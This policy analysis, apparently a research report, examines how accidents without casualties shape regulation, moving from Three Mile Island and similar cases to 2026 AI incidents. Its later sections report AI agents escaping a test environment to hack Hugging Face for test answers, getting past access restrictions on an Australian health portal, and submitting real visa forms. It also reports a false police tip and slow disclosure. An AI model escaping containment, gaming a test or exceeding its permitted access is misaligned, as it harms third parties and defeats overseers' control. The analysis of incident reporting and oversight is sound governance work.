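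Many of these events also had a ready remedy, though LTCM lacked a good one. The remedies varied more in cost, from moving a helicopter route to replacing a refinery's hydrofluoric acid.

Authority makes change easier and faster, but it does not give a regulator a reason to act. It probably explains much of the difference between the British pension crisis and LTCM, but LTCM is the only one of the seven failures in which the regulator clearly lacked the power to impose the obvious remedy. The FAA could have ordered a new door for the DC-10 or moved the helicopters, and the NRC could have ordered better training after Davis-Besse in 1977.

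These patterns are only suggestive. Six yes-or-no features can combine in

2⁶ = 64

ways, more than three times the number of cases, so some pattern would probably appear by chance. The entries are also judgements, and anyone who makes them already knows how each story ended. This is a particular problem with weak opposition, because opponents tend to look weak once they have lost. Nor can the 11 successes out of 18 serve as a success rate, because remembered cases overstate how often harmless events matter.

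### What an event signals

Three Mile Island was the leading example in research on why some small accidents cause so much alarm. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, described surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards. How much people dreaded a hazard and how unknown it seemed accounted for much of the pattern in their answers. Dread was highest for hazards that seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. A hazard could seem unknown because it was new or hard to observe, for example. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

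Slovic argued that an accident's consequences depend partly on its signal value, meaning what it suggests to people about the risk. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, gives the example of a train wreck that kills many people but causes little wider disturbance because everyone understands how trains crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause far more concern if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the risk.

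People can also draw such conclusions from events that are not accidents. If an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may suspect that the managers are hiding something. Even a regulator's statement that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other dangers may suggest that the managers don't care about the people exposed to it.

Kasperson and colleagues explain the wider effects through what they call the social amplification of risk, which has two stages. In the first, scientists, officials, journalists and personal contacts pass on information about an event, and each may strengthen or weaken parts of it. The amount of information matters, as do disputes between experts, dramatic details and the images people associate with the hazard. At Three Mile Island, the report that a hydrogen bubble might explode was both dramatic and disputed. In the second stage, people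 and institutions respond according to their values, the groups they belong to and what they think the event reveals.

Responses to an event can have effects far from where it happened. After Swiss authorities destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide sales of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent, including sales by French producers who had at first welcomed their rivals' trouble. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor, so public alarm can make a technology more dangerous, at least for a while.

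The same process can also weaken a warning. Kasperson and colleagues mention radon in homes and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that attract little concern. The thousands of close encounters between airliners and helicopters around Washington before 2025 seem to be another example.

This framework is better at explaining alarm than at predicting regulation. Flying is familiar, so a panel blowing out of an airliner should have had less signal value than a fault in a reactor. But the Alaska Airlines incident suggested that Boeing could not control its own factory, and the FAA reacted within a day. The theory can account for this by treating doubts about a company's competence as part of the signal. But almost any failure can raise such doubts, so the theory risks explaining every case afterwards without predicting any. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this and left later research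 to determine whether a full theory could predict the public's response.

### Which events reach the news

An event can only alarm people who hear about it, and deaths strongly affect whether they do. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The evening news on the main American networks covered about 10 percent of them. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 10 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in the number of people injured, made homeless or otherwise affected raised it by only 3 points.

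The type of disaster mattered even more. For every person killed by a volcano, 40,000 people had to die in a drought to have the same chance of coverage. (Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) gives nearly the same ratio from this study for food shortages.) If each tenfold increase in deaths adds 10 points, being a volcano instead of a drought is worth

0.10 × log₁₀(40,000) ≈ 0.46,

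or about 46 percentage points. A sudden, spectacular event can therefore make up for a much smaller death toll, which may help to explain how Three Mile Island got so much attention. However, the study treated a recorded death toll of zero as missing data, so its estimates don't directly cover events that killed nobody.

Fetzer and Garg (2025) also found that foreign disasters got more coverage when more people died. They analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received a large share of the coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less.

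Eisensee and Strömberg also tested whether news coverage changes what governments do. Severe disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the news. They therefore looked at disasters that coincided with the Olympic Games or other big stories, which take up airtime but do not affect how severe a disaster is. During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. For disasters that were borderline newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 points, though this estimate is imprecise. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

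This is good evidence that attention can cause official action, but granting relief is much easier than making a new rule. For most of the period, an American ambassador could release up to $25,000 by declaring a disaster, and no industry stood to lose from the decision. Attention probably has less effect when someone with money and lawyers opposes government action.

### Which events change the agenda

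Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that attention matters most when a group of experts or campaigners is ready to use it. In the United States, earthquakes have led to far more policy change than hurricanes. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, found that only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, influenced state policy as much as several California earthquakes did.

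One reason is that a large professional community works on earthquakes. Seismologists and structural engineers spent decades pressing for research and safer buildings, and they won a national programme in 1977. Witnesses who spoke to Congress about earthquakes in general mostly discussed this programme, while witnesses on hurricanes mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not a particular storm had prompted the hearing.

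Measures to reduce hurricane damage also met more resistance, because they often restrict where people can build, which is generally unpopular. Engineers can strengthen a building against an earthquake. Earthquakes also arrive without warning, which makes people dread them more. Birkland's comparison is therefore evidence that advocates and weak opposition both matter, but it can't separate their effects from that of dread.

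California also learned from a disaster elsewhere. Birkland links two state laws of 1986 to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. That earthquake was rather like a near miss for Californians, since it did them no harm but suggested what could happen to their own buildings. The state already had the experts and institutions needed to act on it.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill shows that visible damage can help pass a law that is already under consideration. Nobody died when the tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, but Birkland found that public outrage broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. In Birkland's view, Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were less tangible. This is fair for Congress, which passed no comparable law, but the NRC changed a great deal under its existing powers, so looking only at Congress misses much of what harmless accidents change.

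### The same accident in Sweden and France

Three Mile Island affected public opinion differently across countries, which suggests that an accident's own features do not alone determine the response. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Sweden and Canada, hardly changed in Japan or West Germany, and, if anything, fell in France. In polls collected in Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, 97 percent of the French had heard of the accident, 76 percent considered it serious or catastrophic, and only 13 percent thought that France was immune from such an accident.

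The strongest political reaction to the Three Mile Island accident was in Sweden. Olof Palme, the leader of the Social Democrats, had long supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum on it. On 4 April 1979, a week after the accident, he backed one, and the other parties agreed within hours. *Saving Swedish Energy Policy* (Lofstedt, 1992) attributes the change to fear of losing more voters to the anti-nuclear Centre Party in the September election. The Centre Party had campaigned on nuclear waste since 1972, and the issue had helped to drive the Social Democrats from power in 1976 for the first time in over 44 years. Holding the referendum after the election kept nuclear power from dominating the campaign.

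In March 1980, Swedes voted on nuclear power, choosing among three options that would all eventually end its use. Two of them, which together won 58 percent of the vote, allowed the country to finish and use 12 reactors before gradually closing them. The third, which won 38.7 percent, would have closed the six existing reactors within ten years and abandoned the six under construction. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980) described the result as voters accepting an expansion from six reactors to as many as 12, which was true in the short term.

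In June 1980, Sweden's parliament adopted a plan to close all 12 reactors by 2010. But only a year after the 1980 referendum, polls showed support for nuclear power rising again. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, when parliament voted to let owners replace them. The Three Mile Island accident quickly changed official policy but did not create enough lasting support to carry it out.

By contrast, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing ordered faster construction of nuclear plants during the crisis in Pennsylvania. Prime Minister Raymond Barre said that France must choose between nuclear energy and "economic recession and mass unemployment", according to *N-plant area ‘now safe’*, an April 1979 newspaper report.

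The accident changed little in French energy policy, but France did improve its safety measures. According to the same report, the government ordered far-reaching checks on 11 working plants and 14 others under construction or authorised. The accident also led plant operators and public authorities to draw up emergency plans in the 1980s, according to ASN (2023), the French nuclear regulator. They held the first emergency exercise in 1980, at the Fessenheim plant.

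The contrast between Sweden and France seems to owe more to politics than to dependence on imported oil, since Sweden also relied on oil for about 70 percent of its energy when the 1973 embargo began. Sweden had an election within six months of the accident and a large party that could win votes from it. France had held its parliamentary election the year before, and its anti-nuclear movement was weak and scattered. The accident was equally frightening and its cause equally clear in both countries, which suggests that organised advocates and weak opposition matter more than the event itself. Sweden's later reversal also suggests that advocates have to stay active after they win.

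### The laboratory lapses of 2014

In June 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revealed that one of its laboratories had sent anthrax to colleagues without making sure it was dead. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, but none became ill. In July, a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and at least two still contained live virus. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a milder sample with a dangerous bird flu virus and sent it to government poultry researchers. Their chickens died, but no people fell ill.

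The CDC closed the two laboratories involved and temporarily stopped its high-security laboratories from sending out biological material. On 17 October 2014, the White House went further and paused federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a pathogen more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause covered experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. Researchers who wanted federal money for these experiments had to comply, but the government could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

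None of the three lapses involved such an experiment. Scientists had argued about this research since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, and in 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar work for a year. In July 2014, soon after the lapses became public, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that could create potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been properly assessed. The White House announcement mentioned the recent safety incidents, so the lapses very likely influenced the timing, but the remedy came from the older dispute.

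The case fits the pattern in the table fairly well. The lapses caused almost no visible loss, but an escape of smallpox or bird flu is frightening and easy to imagine. Organised scientists were already asking for a halt, and the government paid for most of the research, so it needed no new law to pause it. Some virologists objected, but they had far less political power than the railroads or oil refiners. A temporary pause was also easier to accept than a permanent ban. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals.

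The case also suggests that an event need not clearly demonstrate the danger a rule addresses. Three different mistakes within a few weeks made officials' assurances about laboratory safety less believable, and that was enough to help people who were worried about a different kind of experiment.

### Conditions for an international agreement

In debates on AI, a "warning shot" is an event that does limited harm but makes a later catastrophe credible. Researchers in AI governance compared past disasters to find out when such events lead to international agreements. They propose five conditions: an institution that can bring governments together and draft an agreement, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a solution that is ready to use.

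These conditions fit the different results of Three Mile Island and the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began voluntary safety reviews of nuclear plants in 1982. Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and the Soviet Union at first tried to conceal the accident. Within five months, governments working through the IAEA adopted binding conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping affected countries. But Chernobyl killed people, so it is not evidence about harmless events.

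The hole in the ozone layer is a better example. Scientists reported it over Antarctica in 1985, before anyone could identify a particular victim, and governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of the chemicals, had also developed profitable alternatives and dropped its opposition to controls.

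Some of the five conditions matter more between countries than within one. The United States already had regulators that could impose most of the remedies in the table, but nobody can order a government to sign a treaty, so an institution that can organise negotiations matters more between countries. Harm across borders matters for a similar reason, since a country can deal with a purely domestic accident by itself. A clear cause and a ready solution are less convincing explanations, because both were present in most of the domestic failures and so are unlikely to be enough internationally.

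An experienced institution and harm across borders may not be enough to produce strong international rules. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was already in place to respond, but governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 harmed nearly every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in 2025 without the United States and without direct powers of enforcement.

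Treaties therefore seem to need compatible interests among governments more than any other condition, much as regulation within a country needs weak opposition. Both conditions are easy to infer afterward from the fact that the rules were adopted. The ozone case partly avoids this problem because DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed to them.

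## What have AI incidents without casualties changed so far?

By early December 2026, several AI incidents that injured nobody had led to bills, inquiries and voluntary guidance in the United States, and to plans for a new regulator in Australia. Neither country had yet adopted a binding rule for AI companies in response. The US government had taken firmer action in June, temporarily restricting two of Anthropic's models, but that was before the public knew about any of these incidents. Europe and California already required companies to report some AI incidents, mostly those that caused serious harm.

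### Three incidents

All three incidents involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They all happened while a company was training or testing a model.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it five days later.

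An OpenAI agent had entered Australian government websites by then, though OpenAI says it did not yet know. On 18 June, an unreleased model doing research on the internet got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached a section holding private files. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach was one of at least four on Australian government sites and that OpenAI learned of it in August. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company told the government in mid-September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

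Anthropic's incident did even less harm. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. It also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

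| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | By 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Mid-September |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

The Hugging Face intrusion was an accident without casualties, since it compromised part of a company's systems. The Medicare breach was a smaller accident of the same kind. The visa applications did almost no damage and could hardly have ended in disaster. They are better described as a possible precursor, because a model that moves to a live system when its practice system fails could do real damage if the live system controlled something more important.

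### American policy was already changing

The Trump administration took office intending to remove most of the few federal rules on AI. Kahn and Forlini date the change in its approach to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Mythos had not harmed anyone, but its capabilities alarmed national security officials, and financial regulators worried that attackers would use such models against banks.

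In early June, President Trump ordered the government to protect its networks against AI-powered attacks and to set up a classified process for evaluating advanced models' hacking abilities. The order invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but stated that this did not create a mandatory licensing system.

Later that week, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The controls forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a common way of grading such weaknesses. Around the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back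 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI released it widely on 9 July, after talks with officials.

The controls on Anthropic's models are the best example from 2026 of a harmless AI event leading to a binding order. They resemble the FAA's airworthiness directives because the government used existing powers to act on a fault in a product before the fault was known to have hurt anyone. But they applied to only one company and lasted only two weeks.

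This history limits how much change can be attributed to the later incidents. The White House was already reviewing a proposal for an industry body that would set standards for advanced AI when the public heard about the Hugging Face incident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came only a few months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. This fits the research finding that a single event seldom opens a policy window.

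### What the responses amount to

Most of the responses so far are on the lower rungs of the ladder of outcomes. The higher ones are still proposals.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Place on the ladder | Already under way? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch bill in the US House | 23 July | Proposed statute | Unclear | Not law |
| Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 10 September | Inquiry | No | No findings reported |
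| White House demand that companies disclose incidents | October | Demand, with no known penalty | Unclear | Reporting process in preparation |
| US federal practices for AI incidents | October | Voluntary guidance | Probably | Published |
| Australia's rapid review | 24 September – 10 November | Inquiry | No | All 18 recommendations accepted |
| Australia's AI standards | Announced 15 July | Planned statute | Yes | Bill due in 2027 |
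| Australia's AI safety regulator | Announced 10 November | Planned institution | Apparently not | Not yet created |

### Congress reacts

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). The incident almost certainly influenced the timing, but few people can write a serious bill in two days, so the sponsors may already have had a draft.

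Senators took longer to respond. On 10 September, the Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and other cases of "AI models going rogue", and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Both senators cited the Hugging Face incident, so their inquiries easily pass the second causal test.

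ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that lawmakers that week seemed to be responding both to the Hugging Face incident and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Senator Bernie Sanders then announced a bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Kasperson and colleagues had described how a resignation on grounds of conscience can alarm people much as an accident does.

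Congress has often discussed technology without legislating. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but Congress did little to act on the recommendation. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. Neither the Kill Switch bill nor Sanders's proposal appears to have come to a vote by early December, and any bill this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January.

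Hugging Face, the company that suffered the intrusion, did not ask for more regulation either. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need AI models without restrictions, because the leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack. His staff used a Chinese model instead. By contrast, after the collision near Reagan airport, the victims' families pressed Congress for years-old safety measures.

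People also disagreed about what the incident meant. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for safety, considered it clear evidence that nobody knows how to make powerful agents fully safe. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to secure its own laboratory. If so, the obvious remedy was better containment. Both explanations could be true, but they leave legislators without a single agreed fix like the bolts on the Alaska Airlines door plug.

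### The White House asks for disclosure

The administration responded more quickly to Anthropic's disclosures in October. Its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents to the government.

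The announcement does not seem to have relied on a new statute or set a penalty, so despite the word "must", it belongs close to voluntary guidance on the ladder. Companies may still treat it as more than advice, because the restrictions on Mythos and Fable showed that the government could take a model off the market within days.

In 2026, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Two of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), deal mainly with security. The third, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops technical standards.

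Several of the practices address what had gone wrong in the three incidents:

- Companies should limit agents' access to the internet, if possible to a list of approved sites, and monitor the connection.
- They should give agents clear instructions about what is out of bounds.
- They should assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses.
- After an incident, they should check and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume work.

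A strict list of approved sites would probably have stopped the visa applications, if it had left out the live State Department site.

The visa disclosure probably had little influence on the practices, because three agencies are unlikely to have written and agreed on a technical document in the week or so after it. The Hugging Face incident, three months earlier, is a more plausible influence, but the introduction to the practices mentions no particular incident. Much of the advice is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies present it as an extension of existing standards. The incidents probably affected when the practices appeared and which problems they emphasised, but officials worried about Mythos might have wanted something similar without them.

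Kahn and Forlini reported that some AI security experts had predicted policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The Hugging Face incident has not yet had a comparable effect. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force listed urgent fixes for the nation's reactors about four months after the Three Mile Island accident, but nearly five months after the Hugging Face announcement, the closest American equivalent is a list of voluntary practices. The main reason is probably that the NRC already licensed every commercial reactor, whereas no federal agency licenses AI models.

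### Australia's plans before the breach

Australia has promised more than the United States, but it had also planned more beforehand. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised national AI standards, which the government would ask parliament to pass early in 2027 (*AI in Australia's interests*). The standards dealt mostly with data centres' use of power and water, artists' rights, and conditions for training AI models. The government also opened an Office of AI that day and had recently set up an AI Safety Institute.

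On 22 June, cybersecurity agencies from Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners warned that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal four days earlier, but OpenAI says even it did not know this yet.

In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published a consultation paper on the standards, *Getting it right* (2026). It was again largely about data centres, but it also proposed safety conditions for training the most advanced models, including a duty to report incidents, according to Neely (2026) in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the journalist cmwlsn (2026) was pleasantly surprised on 18 September to find these conditions in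 the proposals. Experts had long asked for them, but they had hardly come up before.

The Medicare breach was not yet public, so the reporting duty seems to have come first, but the dates are very close. OpenAI had emailed the government in mid-September, so some officials may have known about the breach when the paper came out. More likely, they had written most of the paper before the email arrived, and the Hugging Face incident could have given them the idea. If it did, an incident in the United States helped shape the Australian proposal, much as the Mexico City earthquake influenced California's laws.

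### What the Medicare breach added

In late September, Albanese told the public about the breach. The government ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The order applied only to the government.

On 24 September, the government also published the terms of reference for a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* gives OpenAI's report of the incident as the reason for the review and says the results would inform AI standards. This is unusually clear evidence that the breach prompted the review, but the standards were already in development before the breach.

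On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists duties the government proposes for developers of the most advanced models, including security controls, risk assessments, outside evaluations and incident reports.

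The recommendations are more cautious than this announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Another is that the government explore ways to support timely reports, including reports of near misses. Accepting the first recommendation does not commit the government to mandatory reporting, though ministers have promised it separately.

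The review also recommended considering a new crime of "failure to prevent" harm. A company could be guilty if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Medicare breach shows why ministers might want such a law. A human hacker might have been prosecuted for what an agent did, but it was not clear that OpenAI had broken any law, and the company will not face criminal penalties.

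Neely confirms that in late November the standards were still awaiting legislation, expected in early 2027. The government had not published the review's findings or the details of the penalties. Australia therefore has accepted recommendations and a public commitment from its prime minister, but AI companies have no new legal duties.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach. The breach probably did prompt the regulator and the possible criminal offence, since neither appears in the July announcement. But Australia already had a plan for AI law. The breach seems to have widened that plan from data centres and training to the behaviour of models, and made penalties more prominent.

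### Why did a minor breach get so much attention?

Albanese gave a vulnerable reading of the breach, calling its direct implications minor but warning that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. Defence Minister Richard Marles gave a more resilient reading at the same press conference, saying that the review had found "really good cybersecurity protections" and that Australians should feel very confident about them (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A government can apparently use both readings at once, treating its own defences as sound and the companies as dangerous.

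OpenAI's handling of the breach also made it look worse. The government learned of the breach about three months after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least part of that time. In their statement, ministers criticised both the breach and the disclosure, and OpenAI apologised for both. The delay suggested that the company might not know what its agents were doing, or might be slow to tell anyone when it found out. This gave the breach the same kind of signal value as the missing bolts at Boeing.

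Australia also had its own reasons to act. It has had an online safety regulator since 2015 and bans children under 16 from holding social media accounts, despite objections from Washington. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told The Straits Times that the government seemed to have decided that local politics favoured action. OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted to take part in large data centres that still needed Australian approval, which gave the government some influence over them. A country less willing to regulate technology might have only accepted the apology and patched the websites.

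### Do reporting laws cover harmless events?

A near miss can influence regulators only if they find out about it. Most existing laws on AI incidents are poorly suited to revealing near misses, because they define an incident by the harm it caused.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four things:

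- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

EU rules do not require companies to report near misses involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. Companies have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That duty uses the same definition of a serious incident, so it does not cover near misses either.

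The European rules still had some effect in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The intrusion compromised a company's systems, which could arguably count as serious harm to property. That argument would be much harder to make for 20 unprocessed visa applications.

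Another limit is that the three incidents happened during training or testing. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The model that entered the Medicare portal had not been released, so a law written for products on the market might not apply to it even if the harm had been greater.

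California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a company loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

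Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. A loss of control without injuries, which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face, is not reportable on its own. The company must report a qualifying event to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

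New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version includes some events that have not yet caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues were already describing this change before the three incidents became widely known, so, like SB 53, it was not a response to them.

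The federal practices of October 2026 go much further. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directs the agent, because those are closer to ordinary hacking.

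A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An event can qualify without nearly causing a disaster. For example, an agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment could qualify, even if it would have done nothing dangerous outside.

Applying the definitions to the three incidents shows how much they differ. Except for Herbosch's view, the entries are interpretations of the wording, not rulings by an authority.

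| Incident | EU serious incident | California and New York critical safety incident | US federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, according to Herbosch | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes |
| Visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Must companies report it? | Yes, if it qualifies | Yes, if it qualifies | No |

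The definition that best fits the incidents is therefore the only one without legal force. If Australia passes a law based on its review, it could be the first of these governments to require reports of misaligned behaviour even when the behaviour caused no serious harm.

The federal agencies have not yet agreed how to rank incidents. Under the practices, companies should set their own severity criteria, and common scores are left for future work. Regulators would need something like the NRC's precursor scores to distinguish trivial escapes from serious ones. Without it, they could have the same problem as the FAA, which had thousands of records of close encounters but no standard definition of "too close".

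### What a reporting deadline would change

Australian companies must already disclose some cyber intrusions within 72 hours, and experts told The Straits Times that the new rules might require something similar for AI. Such a duty can't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of how much it would help.

About 89 days passed between 18 June and the middle of September. OpenAI noticed the breach at some point in August. If it noticed on 1 August, it then took about 45 days to tell the government, and a three-day limit would have saved

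45 − 3 = 42 days,

or nearly half of the delay. If it noticed on 31 August, the limit would have saved only about 12 days. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took roughly two months to detect the false tip and perhaps a week or two to tell the police, so a deadline would have made even less difference.

Better monitoring would have helped more in both cases. The federal practices recommend it, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors have large gaps. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated systems reported 38 percent of incidents. They also note that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

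Companies may also hesitate to report what they find. Hoefer observes that a candid report can reveal what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards were too weak. That information would be useful to other developers, but also to a prosecutor or someone suing the company. American aviation dealt with this problem by having NASA collect pilots' reports and remove their names. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and the details of an incident would often identify the company.

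Australia's review recommended exploring legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the existing limits on how the government can use information about cyberattacks. But it also recommended considering criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harm. A company that discovers a near miss might reasonably fear that reporting it would help prove the company had ignored a known danger. If Australia adopts both ideas, legislators will need to specify whether prosecutors can use a voluntary report of a near miss as evidence.

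## Would further AI incidents with little harm lead to binding rules?

More incidents like those of 2026 would probably help produce binding rules on reporting and testing, since legislators in the United States and Australia have already proposed such rules and OpenAI has asked for them. Limits on AI models' capabilities seem much less likely, because they would cost the industry far more. People worried about AI were debating how much to rely on such "warning shots" well before July 2026.

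### Do incidents add up?

The hopeful view rests on four premises:

1. Officials discount a danger while it is hypothetical.
2. A real incident makes the danger credible, even if it does little harm.
3. Each incident adds to the alarm from earlier ones.
4. Alarmed officials adopt rules that address the danger.

Reactions to the Hugging Face incident support the first two premises. Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that until recently people had often dismissed misaligned AI as science fiction. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, told them that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", but gives him little credit for this because he had known the arguments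 about AI risk for years. His sense of danger seems to have changed more than his beliefs, as with the students in the Mars rover experiment, though his rose and theirs fell.

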